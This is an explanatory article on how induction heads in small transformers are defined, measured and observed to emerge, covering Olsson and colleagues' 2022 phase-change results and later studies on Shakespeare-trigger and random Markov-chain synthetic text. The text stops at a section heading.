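# How induction heads emerge in small models trained on synthetic text

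## What an induction head is and how its appearance is measured

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described and named it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), after analyzing language models with only one or two layers. It is now a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of that field, uses it as a case study in three chapters.

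Researchers like induction heads partly because the mechanism is simple enough to trace through the weights of a small model, and partly because of how suddenly the heads appear. A model has almost none for a while, and then they form over a short stretch of training.

### Tokens, loss and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a number called a logit for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if the probability was one half and zero if it was one. Each training update slightly changes the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

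A small model keeps a vector of several hundred numbers for each position in the text. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add, one layer can store information in directions that the token's representation doesn't use, and a later layer can read it.

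Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha(i,j) = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

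where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. Queries and keys thus settle where a head attends, while values and the output matrix settle what it carries over. These are different sets of weights, so a head can attend to the right place and still do the wrong thing with what it finds there.

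Most transformers also contain MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position on its own. Elhage and colleagues left them out to make the analysis tractable, and such "attention-only" models appear throughout the research on induction heads.

### Two heads in two layers

Take the sequence A B C A, where the letters stand for any tokens at all, and consider what should come next.

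In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. In the sequence A B C A, it writes to B's residual stream that the previous token was A. At C it writes that the previous token was B, and at the second A that it was C. This information is added to each token's own representation without overwriting it.

In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the second A from the token A, but it computes its keys from the notes rather than from the tokens at those positions. The query matches the key at B because B carries the note "preceded by A". The head attends to B, and since the value at B carries B's identity, the head's output raises the logit of B. The model then predicts B, continuing the text as A B C A B.

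In a long text, a partly learned match puts little attention on the right position. Suppose the key at B scores 4 against the query and the other three visible positions score 0. The softmax then gives B a weight of $e^4/(e^4+3)$, or about 95%. With a hundred visible positions, the same score would give B only 36%, and the rest would go to irrelevant positions.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, one first-layer head supplied the keys for several induction heads in the second layer. When the current token had not occurred earlier, the induction heads attended to the first token of the text and contributed almost nothing. To test the heads, Elhage and colleagues fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, even though the model had seen nothing like this in training and could not rely on knowing which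 words usually follow which.

Induction usually takes two layers because an earlier head must first store at B the information that A came before it. The attention weight between two positions depends on the query at one and the key at the other. In the first layer, the key at B can reflect B and perhaps its position in the text, but not the preceding A. A first-layer head at the second A can therefore find earlier copies of A, or tokens that usually follow A in the training data, but it can't identify the token that followed A in this particular text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites proofs that one-layer models can overcome this limit only with exponentially larger vectors.

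One-layer models use a cruder method. Elhage and colleagues found that they behave like a table of bigram statistics, which record how often each token follows each other token, combined with a table of "skip-trigrams". A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the pair makes more likely. Many skip-trigrams are a form of copying, in which the head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raises their probability. The table has built-in errors because one set of weights determines where the head attends and another determines what it predicts. A head that favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay". An induction head does not need such a table, because its rule is the same whatever A and B are.

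An induction head can also work without a previous-token head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of another arrangement in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and retrieves its position, and the later head moves that position one step forward. This also takes two heads in two layers, but it works only in models that add position information to the residual stream, which the models trained for the paper do not do.

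Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported a replication that tested how well the simple description fits. He and his colleagues replaced each head's real attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the loss this recovered, compared with removing the head. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to exact A B … A matches (and to the first token) recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The simple description therefore accounts for almost all of the previous-token head's usefulness but leaves roughly a quarter of the induction head's unexplained, even in a tiny model.

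### Scoring a single head

To determine when induction heads appear, researchers need a metric they can compute at every saved checkpoint of a training run. Elhage and colleagues had identified the mechanism from the weights, which is much harder in models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens rules out heads that merely copy plausible tokens.

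The prefix-matching score covers the attention half of this definition. Take $N$ random tokens, write them out twice, and average the head's attention from each token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first. In the version that Aoyama and colleagues use, with $N = 50$:

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} \alpha(i,\; i-N+1)$$

Suppose $N$ is 4 and the sequence is K Q M T K Q M T. The second K is at position 5, and its target is the Q at position 2. The targets of the next three tokens are at positions 3, 4 and 5. If the head puts weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on those four targets, its score is their average, 0.75. A head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would give its targets 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, and score about 0.16. That is high for a head that isn't performing induction, which is one reason to use longer sequences. With $N =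 50$, even attention scores about 0.014.

The test sequences vary from paper to paper. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 tokens four times and averaged over 10 sequences. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) repeats 50 tokens four times. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses 50 tokens written twice and averages over 40 sequences. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a related attention score to find the window of checkpoints in which a head forms. Its sequences are only 8 to 20 tokens long, so a head that spread its attention evenly would already score somewhere between 0.03 and 0.08. These differences can change what a score of 0.1 means, but they hardly affect the meaning of a score of 0.8.

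Prefix matching doesn't measure what a head does with the token it has found. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that two of the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinarily trained model pushed the correct token down instead of up, as did six of the ten in a comparison model whose training treated repetition differently. Olsson and colleagues had already noticed a few such heads in their models with more than 16 layers. A single measurement at the end of training can also understate prefix matching, because in the 2025 paper's ordinarily trained model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% at some point, but their scores spiked early and then decayed.

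Logit attribution measures the copying half of an induction head's behaviour. Researchers multiply the head's output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vectors into logits, which shows how much the head by itself raises each token's logit. They then compare the target token with the other tokens in the sequence. If the head raises the logit of the target token, B, by 3 and those of the other tokens by 1 in total, B's share of the increase is 0.75. Olsson and colleagues centre the logits, keep only the increases and rescale the share to run from −1 to 1.

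The copying score is calculated along the direct path from the head to the output, so it leaves out any effect that passes through later layers, as Aoyama and colleagues point out. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model of Olsson and colleagues has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. On text in several languages, it attends to the word that it would make sense to translate next. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output further.

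Papers differ on whether the test should include copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for prefix matching alone, citing an earlier pruning experiment in which a model's total copying ability fell almost in a straight line from the first heads removed, as it would if nearly every head copied a little. Elhage and colleagues had found something similar in a one-layer model, where 10 of 12 heads copied significantly and none could have been an induction head. This is a good argument against using copying as the only criterion, but not against combining it with prefix matching, and the suppressing heads are a fairly strong reason to use both. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires both, and counts a head as an induction head if it exceeds the 95th percentile on each score.

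That percentile cut-off ranks heads only against others in the same model, as does the common practice of taking the top few. Both methods will therefore select some heads even at the start of training, so the raw score curve is a better guide to when induction heads emerge. Aoyama and colleagues fit connected straight lines to the best prefix-matching score over training and take the first bend as the emergence point.

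### Scoring the whole model

Two further measures are based on the model's predictions rather than on individual heads. Repeated-sequence accuracy, which Aoyama and colleagues call associative recall, again uses random tokens written twice. It is the share of tokens in the second copy that the model ranks first. It tests the finished behaviour directly, but it doesn't identify the components responsible or capture partial progress. If the right token rises from last place to second in a vocabulary of 50,257, accuracy doesn't change. The average rank of the right token, which Aoyama and colleagues also track, does reflect that improvement. When they trained a GPT-2-style model with 125 million parameters, all the measures jumped at about the same time, with accuracy rising slightly later than the rest. Two papers can therefore differ a little on when induction "appeared" simply because one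 measured heads and the other measured predictions.

The token-loss difference is the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th. It measures how much the model's predictions improve when it has more preceding text, and it requires no artificial test sequence. Olsson and colleagues use it as their measure of in-context learning, which is improvement in prediction that comes from the text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability (as a geometric average) at position 500 as at position 50.

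This is the least specific of the measures, because anything that makes later text easier to predict will raise it, whether the model is copying a name or identifying the text as a legal contract. It leaves out what the model gains in the first 50 tokens, which is a lot. Olsson and colleagues found about the same difference in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters, because the large model gets most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. The difference can also increase when a model gets worse. Removing heads that were not induction heads often increased it, probably because the damage hurt ordinary prediction and left more room for context to help.

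It also captures only one meaning of "in-context learning". Many researchers use the term for performing a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, and there is evidence that function-vector heads, a different type of head, account for much of that ability.

### The observation of 2022

Olsson and colleagues used these tools to follow 34 transformers through training. Twelve were small models with one to six layers. Half of these models were attention-only and half had MLP layers. Another six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were repeat runs on a different dataset and models with a modified architecture. They trained each model once, on natural text that was mostly filtered web pages and books, with some computer code.

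In every ordinary model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from below 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 nats, and then stayed there. Olsson and colleagues put this phase change at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, although their description of the small models gives 1 to 3 billion. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The overall loss curve showed a visible bump, the only place where it was not smoothly flattening out. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

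Changes in individual predictions also fit the appearance of induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at predicting the last fragment of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One would expect this mistake from a model that had just acquired induction heads.

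All of this is correlation, so Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture. If the obstacle in one-layer models is that the key at B holds no information about A, one can supply that information by hand. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that the head learns in training, unrelated to the attention weights above, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The change serves the same function as the previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change that ordinary one-layer models never have, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the lack of a shifted key held back in-context learning. It does not rule out other contributions in bigger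 models, which could develop other mechanisms at the same time.

The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in which Olsson and colleagues switched off one head at a time and measured the loss again. They first ran the model intact and saved every head's attention pattern. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the attention patterns held at their saved values. In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Because the saved patterns stay in place, removing a previous-token head does not change where the induction head attends. These ablations therefore measure what the induction head contributes once the circuit has found its target, but provide little evidence of how important the previous-token head is to finding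 it.

In an attention-only model, this is close to conclusive. Apart from a rescaling, the logits are a sum of one contribution from each head and one from the current token alone, which carries no context. With MLP layers, the logits are no longer such a sum, and removing a head may disrupt a later layer for reasons unrelated to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models, because the compute required grows faster than model size.

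"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesizes that induction heads, including ones that match similar as well as identical tokens, account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The paper also grades the strength of its own evidence for this hypothesis.

| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
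| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating in the last column looks generous for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The full-scale models had only 14 or 15 saved checkpoints each, at doubling intervals. For most of them, one checkpoint fell at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion. Nearly the whole phase change lies between these two measurements, so two curves that appear to rise together may have risen at quite different times. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also raise a deeper one, that the phase change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be only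 one of several results of that ability, and in a large model the others could matter more. Later researchers tested the hypothesis by changing the pretraining data, and their results narrow it considerably.

### The case for invented text

The 2022 interventions changed the model but barely changed the training text. Olsson and colleagues repeated the small runs on books alone and saw the phase change again. But books repeat names and phrases much as web pages do, and nobody had controlled how often, how far apart or how reliably they repeated. It is hard to tell from such runs whether induction heads form because repetition is common, because it is reliable, or because the model has used up easier ways of lowering the loss.

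In natural text, it is unclear which simpler strategies would be enough to predict a token. When a model predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs", it may be using an induction head or a simpler head that copies any recent surname. For a common phrase such as "thank you", bigram statistics learned in training are enough. Each of these strategies lowers the loss, and the loss curve combines their effects.

Synthetic text avoids this problem. Researchers can choose the rule that generates it, draw new pairs for every sequence so that memorising them is useless, and calculate in advance how well each strategy could possibly do. In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Tom Lieberum reported that, on a synthetic dataset, models easily learn induction with a context of only four tokens, the length of A B A B. He took this to mean that the context a model needs depends mostly on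 the data, specifically on how useful induction is for the task. Synthetic tasks also make the circuit easier to observe. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), where the whole task is to find a match and copy what came after it, previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second appear together at around update 200, just as the loss drops.

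## Small transformers trained on invented text

A model trained only to find a match and copy what came after it has little else to learn. Predicting real text is also easier for a model that knows which words usually follow which, or that keeps a rough count of what is common in the current document. Two studies each built one of these alternatives into invented text and followed small transformers as they moved on to induction. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) mixed associations that hold in every sequence with a few that hold only within a single sequence. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) used no permanent associations and drew a new random process for every sequence.

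### Shakespeare's characters with a few changing rules

Bietti and colleagues took the bigram statistics of a small corpus of Shakespeare with 65 distinct characters and used them to generate most of their artificial text. The exceptions are a few "trigger" characters, whose successors change from sequence to sequence. The procedure for one sequence is as follows:

1. Choose the triggers. They are either the same characters every time (fixed triggers) or a new draw, weighted by how common each character is (random triggers).
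2. Draw one output character for each trigger, usually with all 65 characters equally likely.
3. Draw a first character and then add one character at a time, up to 256. After an ordinary character, the next one follows the Shakespeare statistics. After a trigger, the next one is always that trigger's output character.

If "e" is a trigger with output "k", every "e" in that sequence is followed by "k", but in the next sequence the output may be "W". Storing "k after e" in the weights is therefore useless, while storing "u after q" helps almost everywhere.

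Bietti and colleagues first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, using three triggers per sequence. It predicted the output characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were fixed and 95% when they were random. These figures exclude the first occurrence of each trigger, when the output is still unpredictable. A one-layer model reached only about 55%, still far above the 1.5% expected from blind guessing. This is probably because the output characters appear unusually often in the sequence, which a single layer can detect without matching each character to its trigger.

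In the version with random triggers, the second-layer head learned to attend to the successors of any repeated character, as an induction head should. With fixed triggers, it did this only for the characters that had served as triggers in training. The fixed-trigger head should therefore do badly on the standard test with repeated random tokens, even though it solves its own task almost perfectly. To produce a general copying rule, the training text must include tokens whose successors depend on context and must also vary which tokens these are.

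Random triggers create a further difficulty. The head retrieves a successor for every repeated character, but most of these characters are not triggers, so the model has to learn when to predict the retrieved character. Bietti and colleagues found that it often did so when the Shakespeare statistics made that character unlikely. This makes sense because an unlikely successor is good evidence that the character before it is a trigger.

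### Weight matrices as associative memories

To see which parts of the model learn what, Bietti and colleagues treated each weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of input-output pairs. Let $u_i$ be the vector for input $i$ and $v_j$ the vector for output $j$. The matrix

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

stores the pair $(i,j)$ with strength $\alpha_{ij}$. If the input vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ returns exactly the outputs stored with $i$. Long random vectors come close to this. With 128 dimensions, which is what the main experiments use, the overlap between two random vectors of length one is typically around 0.09, so each lookup returns the right output plus a little noise.

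This works well only if the vectors stay put, so Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and several other matrices at their random starting values. Three attention matrices remained to be learned, along with one linear layer after the second attention head. An induction circuit then corresponds to three specific memories:

$$W_K^1=\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top,\qquad W_K^2=\sum_k e_k\,\tilde e_k^\top,\qquad W_O^2=\sum_k o_k\,\bar e_k^\top$$

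The first-layer attention matrix $W_K^1$ links each position vector $p_t$ to the one before it, which makes a previous-token head. This head writes an altered copy of each token vector $e_k$, called $\tilde e_k$, into the next position. The second-layer attention matrix $W_K^2$ links $e_k$ to $\tilde e_k$, so when the current token is A, the second head attends to positions where the previous token was A. The output matrix $W_O^2$ turns $\bar e_k$, the form in which the second head carries token $k$, into a higher logit for $k$. The linear layer can store the permanent Shakespeare bigrams.

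This form makes the circuit easy to test piece by piece. For each matrix, Bietti and colleagues measured the share of intended pairs for which it ranked the right partner first. This let them see a matrix improve well before the model's predictions did.

### Which part has to come first

In one set of runs, Bietti and colleagues removed the linear layer, trained only on the output characters, and froze some of the three matrices until update 300. The two attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. The output matrix learned the right associations by itself while attention was still spread almost evenly over the text. The model's accuracy was still poor, because even attention provides information about which characters are in the sequence but not where they are. The attention matrices could only learn once the output matrix had these associations, because attending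 more to the right position lowers the loss only if the model can already use the information there to make a prediction.

The order in which the two attention matrices learned was less strict. The second-layer matrix learned more easily with the first-layer matrix frozen than the first did with the second frozen, and both benefited from training together. The previous-token head learned early positions much faster than late ones. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to the triggers, which usually first appear early in a sequence. One good match is enough to find the output character, so the model gains little from a previous-token head that works at position 200.

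When everything was trained at once, the model learned the permanent bigrams first, then the output matrix, second-layer attention and first-layer attention, with some overlap. The output matrix improved quickly but hardly helped in-context predictions until the attention matrices had improved too. Aoyama and colleagues likewise summarise earlier work as finding that induction heads emerge after bigram learning.

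In-context learning was slower when the text had fewer triggers, rare fixed triggers, or random rather than fixed triggers. Bietti and colleagues suspect that few or rare triggers slow learning by giving the output matrix fewer output characters to learn from, while random triggers slow it by increasing the number of characters that the second-layer attention matrix has to store. Training on outputs that followed the Shakespeare bigrams also made the model generalise worse to unusual outputs, whereas training on uniformly drawn outputs worked for both usual and unusual ones.

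To check whether this sequence resulted from freezing half the model, Bietti and colleagues repeated the measurements on a model with trainable embeddings, layer normalisation and a proper MLP. The curves looked similar. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head became the previous-token head, but several second-layer heads shared the induction role.

### Why three gradient steps can be enough

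Bietti and colleagues also argue mathematically that gradient descent can build the circuit in three steps, one per matrix. In their setting, the trigger occurs twice, in the middle of the sequence and at the end, and the model must predict the character after the second occurrence.

The first step changes the output matrix. Attention is uniform, so the second head returns an average of the whole sequence. When the right answer is "k", the sequence always contains a "k", while other characters are no more common than usual. The gradient therefore strengthens the link from "k is somewhere in the text" to "predict k".

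The second step changes the second-layer attention matrix. The first layer still averages everything before each position, so each position carries a faint trace of all earlier characters. The right position comes immediately after the trigger, so its average always includes the trigger. The gradient therefore links the trigger as a query to the trace of the trigger as a key.

Predictions are still near chance after the second step, because every position after the trigger's first occurrence carries a trace of it and the second head attends to all of them. The third step fixes this by moving first-layer attention to the immediately preceding position, which leaves the trace only at the position right after the trigger. The formula for the strength of this effect at position $t$ contains a factor of $1/t$, which fits the finding that the previous-token head learns early positions first.

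This explains the observed order nicely, but under conditions the experiments do not meet. It assumes unlimited data, updates the matrices strictly one after another, and needs a vocabulary that is large compared with the length of the sequence. The experiments have 65 characters and 256 positions. It is best read as showing where the first useful signal comes from. (There are other proofs about how training forms the circuit, including one by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*.)

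A follow-up shows how much of the difficulty comes from having to build the previous-token head. In *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025) slightly modified the trigger task by adding the previous token's vector to the input at every position. One layer is then provably enough, and the trained model even handles output tokens that never served as outputs in training. This agrees with the smeared-key experiment of Olsson and colleagues, which gave one-layer models the same information in a different way. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang also found a limit to treating the attention matrix as a memory. In one case they constructed, ordinary gradient descent on that matrix does not converge to the ideal memory, even in direction, and the cosine similarity between the two settles at about 0.58 (1 would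 be a perfect match).

### A new Markov chain for every sequence

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A table of transition probabilities, with one row for each current symbol, describes it completely. Edelman and colleagues drew a new table for every sequence, with all possible rows equally likely, and generated 100 symbols from it. Most of their chains had only two or three symbols. A model trained on such data can only learn how to estimate the transitions from the sequence it is given.

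The best estimate is a simple formula. If symbol $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times with a known successor, and $c_{ij}$ of these successors were $j$, then with $k$ symbols in total

$$P(\text{next}=j \mid \text{current}=i)=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

The added 1 is a smoothing term, which keeps a successor that has not yet appeared from getting a probability of zero.

In the sequence 1 2 1 2 1 3 2 1, the current symbol is the final 1. The three earlier 1s were followed by 2, 2 and 3.

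| Method | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token counts | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Copy the latest successor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bigram counts, unsmoothed | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Bigram counts, smoothed | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

Counting single tokens favours 1, the most common symbol. Copying the token that followed the previous 1 gives 3. The smoothed bigram counts favour 2. The literal copying rule gets the answer wrong because the process is random and the latest successor is only one of three samples.

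Edelman and colleagues call a head that computes the bigram counts a statistical induction head. It uses the same two-layer circuit as before, but the second-layer head spreads its attention equally over all three successors of earlier 1s, so its output is an average in which 2 counts twice. On the text of Bietti and colleagues, predictions about triggers don't distinguish this head from one that copies literally, because a trigger always has the same successor within a sequence. The prefix-matching test doesn't distinguish them either if each random token has occurred only once before, so a high score is compatible with both.

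The trained two-layer models came close to the best achievable loss. Edelman and colleagues found that the first layer attended to the previous token and the second attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. One-layer models never progressed beyond predicting from single-token counts, even with eight times as much training. This limit is specific to transformers. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites work showing that a single layer of Mamba, an architecture without attention, can compute smoothed bigram counts.

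### Three stages and a plateau

The models learned in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. The loss then fell quickly to the level of single-token counts, stayed near it for a long time, and dropped suddenly again to the level of bigram counts. Edelman and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of each method throughout training and found that they were close to those of single-token counting during the plateau. The loss curves of ten runs with different random seeds had the same shape, although the second drop came at different times.

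The word "bigram" can be confusing because bigrams play different roles in the two texts. In the Shakespeare text, they are the easy part, because they are the same in every sequence and the model can store them in its weights. In the Markov text, the model has to get the bigram counts from the context, which is harder and requires an induction circuit.

| | Bietti and colleagues | Edelman and colleagues |
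|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 65 characters | Usually 2 or 3 symbols |
| Same in every sequence | Most bigram probabilities | No particular transition |
| New in every sequence | The successors of a few triggers | The whole transition table |
| Successor within a sequence | Certain after a trigger | Random after every symbol |
| What the model learns first | Permanent bigrams, in the weights | Single-token counts, in context |

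### Do single-token counts delay the circuit?

Edelman and colleagues suspected that the plateau, during which a model relies on counts of single tokens, hinders learning. They trained models on two-symbol chains that varied in how useful those counts were. For example, a chain might repeat the current symbol 90% of the time, whichever of the two it is. Each symbol makes up half of the text in the long run, so their overall frequencies don't help predict the next symbol, but the bigram counts are very informative. Models trained on chains of this kind learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original mixture of chains.

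This shows that changing the data can remove the delay. It is weaker evidence that the single-token solution causes the delay, because the change also makes bigram counts more valuable. In long two-symbol sequences from the original mixture, switching from single-token to bigram counts lowers the loss by an average of about 0.08 nats per token. If the chains are perfectly symmetric, the same switch lowers it by about 0.19 nats. Models might learn faster partly because the switch lowers the loss more. Edelman and colleagues write only that the simpler solution may delay the better one.

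A simplified model with two parts supports the idea. A list of numbers $v_1, v_2, v_3, \ldots$ replaces the first layer and sets how much weight to put on the current token, the one before it, and so on. A small matrix $W$ replaces the second layer and determines which symbols match which. To count bigrams, the model needs all its weight on $v_2$ and a $W$ that matches each symbol only with itself. To count single tokens, it needs the weight on $v_1$ and a $W$ that matches every symbol with every symbol.

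With two symbols, one can calculate the first gradient steps by hand. The first step correctly raises the entries of $W$ for identical symbols about four times as much as the others, but it wrongly favours $v_1$ in the first layer. $v_2$ grows the most only in the second step, once $W$ has begun to match identical symbols. If $W$ changes slowly, the model meanwhile has an almost uniform $W$ and a preference for $v_1$, which is the single-token solution. On symmetric chains, the strong early preference for $v_1$ disappears.

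The calculation also predicted that, on the way to the solution, the first layer should develop a preference for looking back one, three or five tokens rather than two or four, although only looking back one is useful. Symmetric chains show why. The behaviour of each chain depends on a number $\lambda$ between −1 (the symbols always alternate) and 1 (they never change), and the training signal for looking back $d$ tokens is proportional to the average of $\lambda^{d+1}$ over all chains. For even $d$ the positive and negative values cancel, while for odd $d$ every term is positive. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss, which is good evidence that the simplified model captures something about the real one.

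The resemblance is limited. When trained in full, the simplified model spent little or no time on the single-token plateau, which it was meant to explain. The order of the layers was also less clear in the transformers than in the calculation.

Edelman and colleagues also prove that the simplified model can reach the bigram-count solution in two gradient steps if the second step uses symmetric chains with nearly even probabilities. The main text and the appendix differ on which step needs the higher learning rate. The formal statement in the appendix has rates of order $1/t^2$ for the first step and $1/t$ for the second, where $t$ is the sequence length, so the second is much higher.

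### Why the plateau ends so suddenly

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) helped explain the plateau in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* by proving that simpler counting solutions are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes. A model that predicts as well as possible from single-token counts still makes errors, but for each way of adjusting those counts, the errors cancel out on average. The gradient approaches zero as sequence length and weights grow to infinity. In a task where each token depended on the previous three, the loss plateaued at the levels expected from counting single tokens, pairs and triples.

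If the surface were completely flat, it would be hard to explain why models reliably leave the plateau in the right direction. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains this using a simplified transformer for the same kind of task. Only two of its parameters matter on the plateau. One controls how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and the other controls how strongly the second layer matches the current token against the first layer's output. A rough calculation suggests that neither parameter is useful without the other, but Gibson and colleagues calculated more carefully and found two slight statistical biases that increase both.

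The bias towards the previous token comes from a small tendency of random chains to go back to where they have just been. With ten symbols, the chance of returning to the same symbol after two steps is about 10.8% on average instead of 10%. Attending to the previous token therefore improves predictions a little right away, although the finished circuit doesn't use it like this. (For two symbols, this tendency is the average of $\lambda^2$, the same quantity that favours looking back one token in the simplified model of Edelman and colleagues.)

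The other bias affects matching. Suppose 2 usually follows 1. Even while the first layer is averaging over the whole text, its average at each 2 contains slightly more 1s than usual, because a 1 often comes just before it. Matching the current 1 against these averages therefore shifts attention slightly towards 2s. This effect is the larger one in long sequences, so the second layer again learns ahead of the first.

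Both parameters grow slowly at first, and the loss hardly changes. Once they are large enough, the softmax starts to concentrate attention on a few positions, each parameter makes the other more useful, and the loss drops sharply. On this account, the circuit grows throughout, and it is mostly the loss that changes suddenly.

Gibson and colleagues tested the theory by removing one of the biases. They generated sequences and replaced the second-to-last symbol with a new random draw, which destroys the tendency to return but leaves the rest of the sequence intact. As the theory predicts, attention to the previous token then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory fits plain stochastic gradient descent with simple relative positions. More sophisticated optimisers and position schemes have effects it does not capture, so it may not apply exactly to the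 models of Edelman and colleagues, who used AdamW.

### Longer matches and smoothed counts

Edelman and colleagues extended their task to text in which each symbol depends on the two before it. Transformers with three heads per layer went through four stages (uniform guesses, single tokens, pairs and triples), with a plateau and a drop between stages. Models with only one head per layer got no further than pairs, because the first layer has to record two earlier tokens at each position and one head isn't enough.

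Exact matches become rare in this kind of text. With five symbols there are 25 possible pairs, so a sequence of 64 symbols contains each pair only two or three times. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) found that trained induction heads handle this with two forms of smoothing. The circuit can perform both without extra parts.

One of them uses the beginning-of-sequence token that many models place before the text. The head can give this token a fixed amount of attention and read from it an even mixture of all symbols. In the sequence 1 2 1 2 1 3 2 1, if the head puts 1/6 of its attention on each of the three successors of 1 and the remaining 3/6 on the beginning-of-sequence token, that token adds 1/6 to each symbol. The totals are 1/6 for 1, 3/6 for 2 and 2/6 for 3, which equal the smoothed counts in the table.

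The other form relies on imperfect matching. If the attention weights are moderate, positions that don't match still get some attention. If a matching position gets ten times the weight of a non-matching one, the three successors of 1 in the example have a combined weight of 30, and the four other positions (holding 1, 1, 2 and 1) have a combined weight of 4. The predicted probabilities are 3/34 for 1, 21/34 for 2 and 10/34 for 3. With two-token contexts, a position that matches on one token gets more attention than one that matches on neither, so the head uses shorter matches when there is no full match.

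Trained models used whichever form suited the data. When the contexts were unrelated and a beginning-of-sequence token was available, the models used the token and predicted almost as well as possible. In another version of the task, where contexts that shared their latest token tended to have similar successors, the models also attended to partial matches and gave more weight to matches on the more recent token. A hand-built circuit with two adjustable numbers did as well as the fully trained transformers, which suggests that D'Angelo and colleagues have identified nearly everything that matters in this task.

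The idealised induction head in the replication that Scherlis reported attended only to exact matches, so soft matching may also be part of what it lacked.

### A limited supply of chains

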